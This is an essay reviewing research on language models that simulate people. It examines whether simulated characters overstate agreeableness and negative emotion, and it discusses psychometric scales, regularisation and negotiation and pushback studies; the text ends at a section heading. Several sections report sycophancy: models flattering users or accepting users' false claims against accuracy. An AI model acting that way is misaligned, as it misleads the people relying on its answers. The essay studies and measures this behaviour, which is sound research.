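# Overstated agreeableness and negative emotion in language models that role-play people

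## Personality traits, role-play and what counts as overstating a trait

Given a few lines about a retired nurse with a short temper, a large language model can fill in a survey, argue with a neighbour or complain about a late parcel in the nurse's voice. Social scientists use such simulated people to pilot studies before paying for human participants. Companies use them to test products, and developers use them to generate conversations for training other models. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the research and judged the method ready for pilot and exploratory work, with wider use possible later.

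All of this depends on simulated people behaving roughly as real people do. One worry is that they are too nice, conceding arguments, forgiving quickly and trusting strangers. Another is that a character described in the prompt as anxious or gloomy will seem far more distressed than a similar real person would. Psychologists would class the niceness as agreeableness and the distress as neuroticism, and both terms have fairly exact meanings.

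### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

The Big Five is the standard description of personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a matter of degree, and most people score somewhere in the middle.

Agreeableness is the tendency to be warm, trusting, cooperative and averse to conflict. Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* divides it into compassion (a feeling), respectfulness (a way of behaving, which includes holding back aggressive impulses) and trust (a belief about other people). A courteous character who suspects everyone's motives is high in respectfulness and low in trust, and a simulation could portray the courtesy accurately but not the suspicion.

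Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, sadness, anger and other negative emotions easily and often. In the same questionnaire, its facets are anxiety, depression and emotional volatility, meaning mood swings and a quick temper. Soto and John renamed the trait "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis, but most work on language models still uses "neuroticism".

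The BFI-2 consists of 60 short statements that complete the phrase "I am someone who...". The respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait has twelve statements, six of which are reverse-scored. For example, "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" counts towards agreeableness. "Starts arguments with others" counts against it, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, and a 2 becomes a 4. The trait score is the average of the twelve. The reverse-scored statements offset agree bias, the habit of agreeing with everything. Someone who answers 5 throughout scores 3 for agreeableness.

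A score of this kind is an estimate, and imprecision in a real person's score affects any comparison with a simulated person. When Soto and John had 110 students repeat the questionnaire after eight weeks, the two sets of scores correlated at .76 for agreeableness and .81 for neuroticism. When friends, partners and other acquaintances rated 184 students, their ratings correlated with the students' own at .56 on average across the five traits.

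It is also odd for a model to overstate both agreeableness and negative emotion, because the two traits are mildly negatively correlated in people (about −.3 in both of Soto and John's validation samples). Most of that correlation comes from particular facets. Volatile people tend to be less respectful (about −.3), while anxiety and compassion are practically unrelated. A kind character who worries is therefore ordinary, but one who flies into rages is rarer. A model that exaggerated both traits in every character would get the relation between them wrong as well as their levels.

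### HEXACO, and why its results do not pool with the Big Five

Some researchers use a six-trait system called HEXACO instead of the Big Five. It adds Honesty-Humility and keeps extraversion, conscientiousness and openness much as they were. Its other two traits, Agreeableness and Emotionality, differ from their Big Five counterparts, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, build Emotionality from fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Only anxiety has a clear counterpart among the BFI-2's neuroticism facets. Sentimentality covers strong attachment to others and sensitivity to their feelings, which is closer to compassion in the Big Five. Emotionality doesn't include anger, which falls under low Agreeableness instead. HEXACO Agreeableness consists of forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility and patience, and people who score low on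 it hold grudges and lose their temper. Emotionality has no depression facet either. The closest trait, a sense of personal worthlessness, marks the low end of Extraversion.

Ashton and Lee (2009), in *The HEXACO–60*, gave 464 students questionnaires for both the HEXACO and the Big Five to measure how far the two systems overlap. The two versions of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness correlated at .74 to .80. HEXACO Agreeableness correlated with Big Five agreeableness at only .57, and HEXACO Emotionality with Big Five neuroticism at .53. Squaring these correlations shows that the first pair shares roughly a third of its variation and the second a little over a quarter. HEXACO Extraversion correlated with neuroticism almost as strongly as Emotionality did, at −.51. In an older community sample, which took the two questionnaires nine years apart, the agreeableness pair and the Emotionality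 and neuroticism pair again had the lowest correlations.

*Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity* describes the two HEXACO traits as roughly rotated versions of the Big Five ones, meaning that each HEXACO trait combines parts of both Big Five traits.

The same role-play error can therefore affect HEXACO and Big Five scores differently. If a model cannot make a character lose their temper, the error appears on HEXACO as too much Agreeableness, with Emotionality unaffected, but on the BFI-2 mostly as too little neuroticism. If a model makes every character weep at farewells and ask for comfort, HEXACO Emotionality rises, while Big Five neuroticism may hardly change. Emotionality and neuroticism correlate at about .5, so the size of an error on one is a poor guide to its size on the other, although researchers sometimes treat the two as interchangeable (*The genetics of neuroticism and human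 values* uses HEXACO Emotionality to measure neuroticism). Anxiety is the safest basis for comparison because both scales include it.

### How a model learns to answer, and whom it tries to please

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first stage produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A base model has no fixed personality. If it receives the start of a bitter forum argument, it will most likely continue the argument.

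Further training turns the model into an instruction-tuned model, which follows instructions and acts as a helpful assistant. In much of this training, people compare alternative answers and mark the better one, and the training then makes answers like it more probable. Because these people are judging an assistant, they mostly reward help, clarity and good manners. They seldom have reason to ask whether an answer is what a particular person, such as an irritable man of fifty, would have said.

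A well-known by-product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the model to confirm that they should go to the restaurant instead of the movie. The model tends to agree, and it also tends to agree if the user asks the opposite. They extend the idea to simulation, where the harm is that a simulated person is more eager to please than the real one would be, and compare it to social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. They suggest that sycophancy may explain why Xie and colleagues found GPT-4, a model from 2023, more trusting than people in trust experiments, and they report that none of the simulation studies they reviewed had discussed sycophancy explicitly.

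Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user, is easy to confuse with agreeableness, which in a simulation is a trait of the character being played. If a user plays a tenant and the model plays a landlord who lowers the rent at the first request, either could be the cause. If both characters are simulated, with no user in the scene, and the landlord still gives in, sycophancy is a less obvious explanation.

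Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can show what the later training did, but this is hard to do with questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, all now old. They presented each statement separately and took the rating to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Scores were more reliable and valid in larger and instruction-tuned models. A base model's agreeableness score may therefore be lower or higher than its instruction-tuned version's, or it may be mostly noise.

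### Four ways to set up a simulated person

A persona prompt specifies the person a model should play. It can range from a few adjectives to a full interview transcript, and its content determines which errors a researcher can see.

In the simplest setup, the researcher gives the model a questionnaire without assigning it a persona, and the scores form the model's default profile. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compiled such profiles for six model families in *Humanizing LLMs*. A default profile does not correspond to a particular person, so it can only be compared with a population average. A model without a persona also may not be playing a person at all.

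Many studies give the model demographic facts instead of personality traits, such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", and leave it to fill in the personality. Anthis and colleagues warn that an instruction-tuned model may treat a mentioned group as a hint about what the user wants to read, and produce the most typical member of that group every time. In these studies, researchers can compare group averages and the spread within each group with survey data.

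Researchers can also state a trait level directly in the prompt, for example by describing the character as "very anxious" or "slightly trusting". Serapio-García and colleagues built a scheme of nine levels from 104 adjectives, and added short biographies to vary the answers. Stating the level is the cleanest way to measure how strongly a model responds to a change in the trait, because the researchers know exactly which level they requested. It is also the least realistic way, since people don't have their trait levels stated at the start of every conversation.

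The most detailed set-up uses a real person's own words. Anthis and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for one to two hours each and put each transcript into the prompt. The simulated people's survey answers predicted the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Emails, messages and social media posts could be used in the same way. Comparing each simulated person with one real person reveals errors that cancel out in a group average.

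### Where "regularisation" comes from

A child who says "goed" for "went" has replaced an irregular form with a regular one. Linguists call this regularisation, and they also use the word when learners hear several forms mixed unpredictably and settle on one. (In machine learning, the word instead refers to techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.) *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes a child who learned American Sign Language from parents who had learned it late and signed inconsistently. The child signed much more consistently than they did.

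*The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) describes an experiment by Hudson Kam and Newport in which adults heard an invented language. Each noun appeared with its main determiner, a word like "the", 60% of the time and with a random alternative the rest of the time. The adults used the main form about 70% of the time when there were two alternatives and nearly 90% when there were sixteen. Children go further and tend to drop all forms but one, though *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes the difference between children and adults as one of degree.

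Ferdinand and colleagues define regularisation as a loss of entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. For options with probabilities p, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Their definition also covers variation that is lost when word choice comes to depend on context. If speakers use four determiners in the same mixture with two classes of noun, knowing the noun doesn't help a listener predict the determiner, and 1.97 bits of uncertainty remain. If they instead use two of the determiners only with one class and the other two only with the other class, knowing the noun leaves only 1.00 bit. About half the variation has gone, but counting the words would not reveal the loss, because each determiner can still be exactly as frequent overall as before.

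The same kind of loss applies to personality, with behaviour in place of the determiner and trait level in place of the noun class. In a hypothetical example, agreeable people give way in 70% of disagreements and disagreeable people in 30%, while a model's agreeable characters give way in 95% and its disagreeable ones in 5%. With equal numbers of each type, half of all disagreements end in a concession, both among people and among the model's characters. But once the trait is known, the remaining uncertainty about whether someone will give way is 0.88 bits for people and 0.29 for the characters, a loss of about two thirds. The model is over-regularising, which means it applies the link between trait and behaviour more uniformly than people do.

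According to the systematic review *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, agreeable people generally report less anger and irritability than others. However, greater agreeableness was associated with more fear during military deployment and more negative emotion in competitive academic settings. A model that always portrayed agreeable soldiers as calm would reproduce the general pattern but miss these exceptions.

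The similarity is in the output and is not evidence about the mechanism. Ferdinand and colleagues found that people regularise more when they have more items to track, and more with words than with marbles, but neither finding is a reason to expect the same of a language model. In the laboratory, the experimenter also knows exactly what the learner heard, whereas nobody knows exactly what input shaped a model's picture of agreeable people, so data from real people have to stand in for that input.

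Smith and colleagues describe experiments with invented plurals in which each person learned from the previous person's output. Most individuals reproduced the variation faithfully, but small biases accumulated, and after five rounds the most common outcome was a fixed rule for each noun. Biases could accumulate in a similar way when developers train new models on conversations between simulated people, though these experiments are not evidence that they do.

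### Four errors that all look like "too much"

Suppose a study concludes that a model overstates agreeableness. It could mean any of four things.

Mean shift is the difference between the average trait level of simulated people and that of the real people they represent. The slope is how much expressed behaviour changes with each step in the assigned trait, and a slope steeper than the human one is called amplification. Reduced variance means that simulated people with the same trait level resemble each other more than real ones do. A review by Anthis and colleagues cites a number-guessing game, tested by Gao and colleagues, in which models chose 19 or 20 almost every time, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Inflated consistency means that a trait predicts behaviour, or another trait, more strongly than it does in people. Petrov and colleagues, cited in the same review,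 found that both positive and negative correlations between traits were much larger in models than in people.

A simple equation keeps most of this straight. Let z be the assigned trait level on a scale from 1 to 5, and y the level that the character expresses, as measured by a questionnaire answered in character or by a rating of the character's text. The rater may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model used for the purpose. Then

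y = a + b(z − 3) + e

where a is the expressed level of a middling character, b is the slope, and e is everything that makes two people with the same z behave differently. It averages zero. Correlations between traits need a second equation, one for each trait.

In an invented example, humans follow y = 3.0 + 0.4(z − 3) and a model follows y = 2.8 + 0.8(z − 3), ignoring e.

| Assigned level z | Humans express | Model expresses | Difference |
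|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | +0.6 |

Averaged over the three levels, the model understates the trait by 0.2. The lines cross at z = 3.5, and the model overstates the trait in every character above that point. If the trait is neuroticism, characters below the crossing are too placid, and those above it display affective exaggeration, which means they express an emotion more strongly or more often than a person with the same trait score would.

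The sign of the average error therefore depends on who is in the sample. In Ashton and Lee's student data, women averaged 3.64 on Emotionality and men 2.93. With those averages as inputs to the invented lines, the model slightly overstates the women's Emotionality (by 0.06) and understates the men's (by 0.23). It also doubles the difference between women and men, although the equation contains no gender bias.

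When e is included and z has a variance of 1, the total variance of y is b² plus the variance of e. If e has a standard deviation of 0.7 among people and 0.1 in the model, the total is 0.16 + 0.49 for people and 0.64 + 0.01 for the model, which is 0.65 in both cases. The model's steeper slope makes up for its smaller variation in e, so a researcher who checked only the overall spread would find a perfect match, even though the trait correlates with behaviour at about .50 in the people and .99 in the model.

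In any real comparison of slopes, a prompt sets z exactly, but a human z comes from a questionnaire, and measurement error flattens the human line. If the questionnaire's reliability is .8, a measured slope of 0.4 corresponds to a true slope of about 0.5, so a quarter of the gap in the example would be an artefact. There are also few people near the ends of the scale. On the HEXACO–60 the standard deviation is about 0.6 of a point, and even on the scale where top scores were most common, only 0.7% of people reached 5. A character at z = 5 has almost no human counterparts, so the "human" value there is mostly an extrapolation.

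Studies measure different parts of the line. Averaging over ordinary characters mostly measures a, while prompting the model to play very anxious characters also measures b. Two teams can therefore correctly report opposite results for the same model, one finding its characters too calm and the other finding them too distressed.

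## The case that simulated people follow their traits too uniformly and agree too much

Agreeable people can still be stubborn about money, with one particular relative, or at the end of a bad day. According to the over-regularisation hypothesis, a language model playing an agreeable person leaves out most of these exceptions, and the character becomes hard to distinguish from a sycophantic assistant.

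A related hypothesis is that the word "anxious" produces a character who is distressed almost all the time. Searches found no study that makes both claims, so the evidence for the claim about agreeableness has to come from studies designed for other purposes. Some examine how consistent a simulated person's questionnaire answers are with one another, and others count how often the character gives way in conversation.

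### Questionnaire answers that fit together too well

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles, and compared its answers with theirs. GPT-4's answers had higher internal consistency, which is the degree to which answers to different statements about the same trait go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is

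α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For illustration, twelve statements with an average correlation of .3 give an alpha of .84, and with an average correlation of .7 they give .97. In a simulation, an alpha well above the human one is a warning sign, even though questionnaire designers usually want a high alpha. It means that people who are courteous but suspicious, or forgiving but blunt, are too rare among the simulated people.

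Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's simulated answers formed more distinct factors than human answers did. Factor analysis groups statements by how closely the answers to them correlate, and the groups from human answers overlap somewhat. For example, a statement about losing one's temper tends to go with both neuroticism and low agreeableness.

The simulated scores nevertheless matched the real people's scores very closely, so GPT-4 put people in roughly the right order on each trait. Some of that match may be copying, since GPT-4 was given the profiles it had to reproduce. Its role-playing became less robust as the roles became more complex. Adding demographic details changed how well some traits matched, but it made the simulated scores better at predicting outcomes outside the questionnaire. The over-regularisation hypothesis would predict this improvement, because a character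 with only traits to act on has no reason to make exceptions, but most other theories would predict it too.

Serapio-García and colleagues found a similarly strong link in free text. They had a model from Google's PaLM family write social media posts in character, then used software to estimate each character's traits from the posts. The characters' traits predicted these estimates better than people's questionnaire scores predict estimates from their own posts. But the comparison favours the model, because its prompts spelled out a personality, while people post about everyday things without trying to display theirs. Measurement error in the human scores also weakens the human link.

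Both of these studies gave the model a personality to play, but *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) did not. It compared the answers of 111 Italian university students with two sets of 150 questionnaires filled in by gpt-4-turbo, another old model. The prompt for the first set specified only an Italian university student, while the prompt for the second described a particular student by age, gender, subject, housing and employment. The questionnaire had ten statements, two for each trait.

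Both simulated groups scored higher than the students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, and lower on conscientiousness. Carpi and De Vincenzo list no shift in neuroticism. The simulated answers also varied far less. The standard deviation of the students' answers to a statement was usually above 1.2, but in the first simulated set several statements had almost no spread. The personal details in the second set restored only part of the variation. Raised agreeableness is a common finding. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, three GPT models without a persona averaged 4.24 to 4.27 on the trait, compared with 3.66 for people.

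The correlations between traits were also wrong, but this gives the hypothesis little support. In the first set most of them were close to zero, and in the second some had the wrong sign. All 150 answers came from the same prompt, which explains the near-zero correlations. The answers are samples of one character, so there were no differences between people that could make the traits vary together.

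Carpi and De Vincenzo also measured how closely the ten correlations among the five traits resembled the ten human ones. The resemblance was .37 for the first set and .08 for the second, but this is not good evidence that the personal details made the match worse. With only ten pairs of numbers, a correlation of .37 has a 95% interval of about −.3 to .8, so the two figures are compatible with no difference. The study is good evidence that the students the model plays by default are too nice and too alike. It provides little evidence about how strongly traits govern behaviour, because no prompt assigned a trait.

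In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that longer descriptions reduced the variety among personas. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. For each persona, they averaged the model's internal activations over a fixed set of questions, then measured the distances between personas. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the richest. They call this "persona manifold collapse" and report that prompt length alone does not explain it.

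Bhattacharyya and colleagues found similar problems in the models' behaviour, which activations do not directly measure. Groups of people who disagreed strongly with each other did not disagree more in simulation. For GPT-4o's judgements of websites, the correlation between human and simulated disagreement was −.37. In marketing tasks, personas with only an age and a gender predicted real responses with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for customer profiles written by experts.

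These results mostly concern demographic personas, and they show reduced variance, which is not quite the same as over-regularisation. The two can even conflict, because if added detail makes all characters more alike, it should also make agreeable and disagreeable characters more alike, which would flatten the slope between trait and behaviour.

### Disputes over a basketball jersey

A more direct test compares what agreeable people and agreeable characters do in the same situation. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) starts from 248 written disputes in which one participant played a buyer and the other a seller. The buyer has bought a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew, and the two bargain over a refund, the removal of bad reviews and apologies. Each side gets a score from 0 to 100, based on how much it wins on the issues that matter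 to it.

Kwon and colleagues then staged the same dispute between pairs of characters played by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. They drew the characters' Big Five profiles from the distribution among the human participants. Each prompt used 15 adjectives, three per trait, with "very" or "a bit" added to change the strength. They then used a regression to estimate how each side's traits affected the outcome.

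| | Disputes | Effect of own agreeableness on score (B) | Distance from the human estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 248 | 0.69 (p = .679) | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | −4.38 | about 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 250 | −2.50 | about 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 250 | −4.48 | about 2.8 |

In all three models, more agreeable characters got worse deals. Among people, no trait had a significant effect on the score, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that the course of the conversation mattered more than personality.

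The human effect could still be different from zero, however, because the estimate is imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −2.6 to 4.0. Claude's −2.50 lies just inside that interval, and the other two models' effects lie outside it. The proper test is whether each model's effect differs from the human effect. The last column of the table approximates this test, using standard errors estimated from the published p-values. By the usual threshold of about 2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini differ from people, and Claude falls just short. These comparisons assume that a step in assigned agreeableness equals a step on the human questionnaire, but the match is approximate at best because the prompts used six levels of adjectives and the questionnaire used five points.

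The design may also have produced part of the effect. In the human data, agreeable people attached more importance to an apology (B = 2.13), so Kwon and colleagues gave agreeable characters a higher weight for the apology and set the other weights at random. But the score uses these weights, so agreeable characters who bargained as hard as everyone else would still score lower if apologies were hard to win and higher if they were easy to win. Real agreeable people have the same preference, but with many exceptions. If the weights followed the regression line without the scatter around it, the researchers had already made the characters more uniform than real people before the models wrote any dialogue.

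The prompts also told every character to offer some compromise whenever it rejected an offer. This instruction may well explain why the models conceded earlier and more persistently than people did, which would otherwise be good evidence that simulated people are too accommodating. It cannot explain why agreeable characters did worse than disagreeable ones, because every character received it.

The other outcomes are useful here because the weights affect them less directly. Kwon and colleagues classified each move in the disputes as cooperative (such as a proposal or a concession), competitive (a threat or an appeal to rules) or neither, and looked at how each side responded to the other. They analysed nine outcomes, including the final results. A character's own agreeableness had a significant effect on five of them in GPT-4o mini, two in Claude, two in Gemini and none in people. As one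 would expect, agreeable characters played by GPT-4o mini and Claude escalated less, and those played by GPT-4o mini and Gemini reciprocated cooperation more often. GPT-4o mini had twice as many disputes as the others, which made small effects easier to detect.

The other traits did not consistently have stronger effects in the models than in people. Extraverted people made more competitive moves (B = 1.74), and this effect was smaller in GPT-4o mini (0.95) and Gemini (1.07). Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and people were more likely to accept one from a neurotic opponent, but none of the three models reproduced either effect. Across all traits and both sides of the dispute, there were seven significant effects in the human data, 18 in GPT-4o mini's, 11 in Gemini's and seven in Claude's. With up to 90 tests per dataset, chance alone would produce four or five.

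The models exaggerated agreeableness but missed the effects of neuroticism on accepting offers. A general tendency to turn traits into rules should not produce this pattern. Even agreeableness was not always exaggerated. When Kwon and colleagues analysed buyers separately, agreeable human buyers were, surprisingly, *less* likely to accept an offer (B = −0.39, p = .049), and GPT-4o mini's agreeable buyers showed the same tendency more weakly (−0.14).

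### Whether agreeable characters become sycophantic

"Sycophancy-like" here means that a character agrees with or gives in to whoever it is talking to more readily than the real person would. The term has to be broader than "sycophancy" because two simulated people in a dispute have no user to please. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) similarly defines "sycophantic" simulated users as "excessively agreeable, approving, or flattering toward others".

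Anthis and colleagues think sycophancy may be more pervasive and harder to remove than the loss of diversity in simulations, because they regard it as a direct effect of instruction tuning and the loss of diversity as an indirect one. However, developers also want their assistants to flatter less, and their work on this may improve simulations too. Improvement is hard to check against human survey data because social desirability bias affects those data as well, so a simulated person who matches them perfectly may still be nicer than the real one.

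In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether agreeable characters are more sycophantic than disagreeable ones. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and used 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model first rated every persona on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then played the persona and responded to 4,950 opinions, typically ending in a question such as "Don't you agree?". Software scored each response by keyword as agreement (1), partial agreement (0.5) or disagreement (0).

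In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed more, with correlations from .22 in MiniCPM4 8B to .87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Shah and colleagues also split the personas into a more and a less agreeable half and calculated Cohen's d, the difference in agreement between the halves in standard deviations. They report a mean of 0.757 for the nine models, although the nine values in their results average 0.80. The abstract also gives a maximum of 2.33, but the largest value in the results is 1.28. In the other four models, the relation was absent or reversed. The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything regardless of persona, and the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, agreed slightly less when the persona was more agreeable (r = −.48).

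A correlation of .87 suggests that simulated people follow their traits too uniformly, but there were no human respondents to compare it with. Real agreeable people presumably agree with more opinions too. Averaging over 4,950 responses also removes nearly all of a character's inconsistency. Human traits predict behaviour much better when researchers average over many occasions, so a fair comparison would need people who had answered thousands of such questions.

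The differences were also small in absolute terms. Llama's personas had an average agreement score of 0.05, and its d of 1.12 corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 between the more and less agreeable halves. Without a persona, the same model scored 0.36. In all nine models with a positive link, the average persona was less sycophantic than the plain assistant. This is partly because the average persona was slightly below the middle of the agreeableness scale. That can't fully explain Llama's result, since even the more agreeable half of its personas averaged only about 0.09.

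Giving these models a persona made them agree less, and making the persona agreeable brought back a little of the agreement. This is some evidence against the idea that simulated people inherit the assistant's eagerness to please. How agreeable the characters seem also depends on the baseline. Nearly all of Llama's characters look independent-minded compared with the plain assistant, but the agreeable ones look sycophantic compared with the other characters. A simulation needs the real person as its baseline.

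Other traits may do more than agreeableness to make a model go along with a user's false claims. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models a short description of someone high in one Big Five trait, then had a user confidently assert 20 false claims. Without a persona, Amazon's Nova Lite went along with 30% of the claims. The agreeable persona raised this to 35%, the open persona to 45% and the extraverted persona to 50%. A sceptical persona lowered it to 5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engagement and enthusiasm weaken a model's resistance more than accommodation does.

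With 20 claims per persona, each claim is worth five percentage points. The agreeable persona accepted one more claim than the control and the extraverted persona accepted four more, but even a difference of four could easily be chance (p = .17, one-sided). Zhang and colleagues reply that all five trait personas moved in the same direction, and calculate a 3.1% probability of this happening by chance. That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they all use the same control, so one unusually low control result would make every persona look sycophantic. The ranking of the traits justifies testing extraversion properly, but it doesn't yet show that extraversion is responsible.

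The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted 15% of the claims under every persona except the neurotic one, where it accepted 20%. This consistency is good in an assistant but a failure in a simulator, because a trusting, conflict-averse person would probably let more false claims pass than a professional sceptic. The failure is the opposite of over-regularisation, because agreeableness had no effect on how many false claims the model accepted, even though the trait was in the prompt and showed in the questionnaire, where the agreeable persona scored 5 out of 5 and the sceptic 2.5.

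### Simulated users who argue more than real ones

If simulated people agree too much, they should seldom object. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Huang selected points where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Five recent models then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back. A message counted as pushing back if it doubted, disputed or rejected the assistant's reply, or insisted on the user's position.

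| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| gpt-6-luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more often than real users, some about twice as often. The true gap may be smaller, because the judge missed some short messages in which real users just repeated a request. The Claude figures also come from only 200 conversations. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to agree too much.

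Huang's main interest was in whether simulators respond to being challenged. The measure is the stance gap,

D = (C − E) for simulated users − (C − E) for real users

where C and E are the rates of pushback after a challenge and after an endorsement. For real users C − E is 12 points. For gpt-6-luna it is zero, so D is −0.12, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to −0.08. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came close to the human difference despite arguing far too much overall. A simulator can therefore have the wrong level and about the right sensitivity, or the wrong sensitivity and a tolerable level.

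gpt-6-luna did respond to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed a user's claim that a judge rated correct, and 58% of the time when the judge rated the claim incorrect. For real users, the rates were much closer, at 7% and 12%. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument. The simulated user, who was supposed to have made the same argument, objected that it was wrong.

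The simulator disputed false claims far more uniformly than people do, which is a kind of over-regularisation, but this made it agree too little. Evidence that simulated people are too regular is therefore not automatically evidence that they agree too much. When Huang told gpt-6-luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, the model corrected its own character's claims less often but still disputed challenges that it judged wrong.

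The simulators may still be too agreeable in manner. After an endorsement, gpt-6-luna acknowledged the assistant's point in 26% of messages, compared with 5.5% for real users. After a challenge, the figures were 16% and 2%. Huang also cites earlier studies in which simulated users were more cooperative than real ones and less likely to leave. Real people who dislike an answer often stop typing. A simulated user who stays, thanks the assistant for its view and then disputes it is very respectful but not especially compliant, and a single agreeableness score would not separate the two traits. None of Huang's simulated users had an assigned personality, so the experiment cannot show whether users assigned agreeable personalities would have behaved differently.

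### Correlations between traits that survive

Some evidence also goes against the claim of uniformity. Han, Kwon and Gratch, in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used identical personality prompts in an ice-breaking conversation, a negotiation, a group decision and a task that called for empathy. The characters' language, behaviour and emotional tone changed with the setting. A model that followed traits as fixed rules would not adapt this way, but only human data from the same settings could show whether the characters adapted as much as people do.

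Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) pose a larger challenge in *Imperfectly Imperfect*. They gave 473 adults in Britain and the United States a set of tests and questionnaires, including a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, and gave the same set to simulated populations of 471. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played four populations, and Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro played one each. Some personas copied the profiles of real participants, and others came from a statistical model of those participants.

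Weatherhead and colleagues then compared the correlations between traits. They counted a human correlation as preserved if the simulated one had the same sign, was clearly different from zero and did not differ detectably from the human one. Eight pairs of Big Five traits correlate in the human sample, and each simulated population preserved between six and eight of these correlations and reversed none. Agreeableness and neuroticism correlated at −.32 in people and between −.35 and −.44 in the seven simulated populations. The correlation was slightly too strong in every simulated population, but the difference was not detectable in any one of them.

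These correlations were not badly inflated, although Petrov and colleagues found that they were in older models, and one might expect the same of any model that turned every trait into a stereotype. But the prompts stated each character's level on all five traits, so the human correlations were already in the input. A model could preserve them by copying the stated levels into the questionnaire, and the answers did follow those levels closely (R² of .79 to .96). The test was also fairly loose, since samples of this size can only detect differences of about .12 or more. The study shows that these models do not distort a personality when the prompt describes all of it, but not what they would fill in for a character described only as agreeable.

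The same experiment contains some of the clearest evidence of over-regularisation, though for a different trait. Each character's prompt specified a level of cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and check an intuitive answer. Two short tests measured this with trick questions, such as how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long (none, because it is a hole). In people, scores on the two tests correlated at only .36, because someone who falls for one trick may well see through the next. In the three simulated populations whose scores varied, the correlation was between .88 and .97, so the characters were more consistently reflective or unreflective than people are. In the four Claude Sonnet 4.6 populations, every character got every question right, including those whose prompts gave them the lowest level of reflection.

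The characters' written decisions were also less varied than people's. In one scenario, respondents decided whether to keep a restaurant booking for a friend's birthday despite conflicting reviews. In another, they decided whether to take a medicine after seeing an alarming video about it. Weatherhead and colleagues coded the responses for 15 behaviours. Each simulated population showed between eight and eleven of these behaviours more often than people did, by at least 20 percentage points, and showed none less often by that much. For example, 22% of people appealed to fairness or loyalty towards the friend or the restaurant, compared with 47% to 75% of the characters.

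Those appeals are consistent with simulated people being too considerate. But simulated people were also more likely to write a hostile rebuke to a second, unhelpful friend in the restaurant scenario, another of the 15 behaviours. About 23% of real people wrote one, compared with 40% to 68% of simulated people, depending on the population.

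## The case that simulated negative emotion is exaggerated

Excessive niceness cannot explain the hostile rebukes in the restaurant scenario, which fit better with affective exaggeration. The strongest form of this hypothesis is that a model told to play an anxious person writes distress into nearly every line, even where a real person with the same trait score would ask a neutral question, such as when a shop closes.

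Even very neurotic people have plenty of calm moments. Whole Trait Theory, which Han and colleagues apply to language models, treats a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states. An anxious person is more anxious on average than a calm person, but their anxiety still varies widely from moment to moment, depending partly on their goals and circumstances.

### How often, how strongly and in which situations

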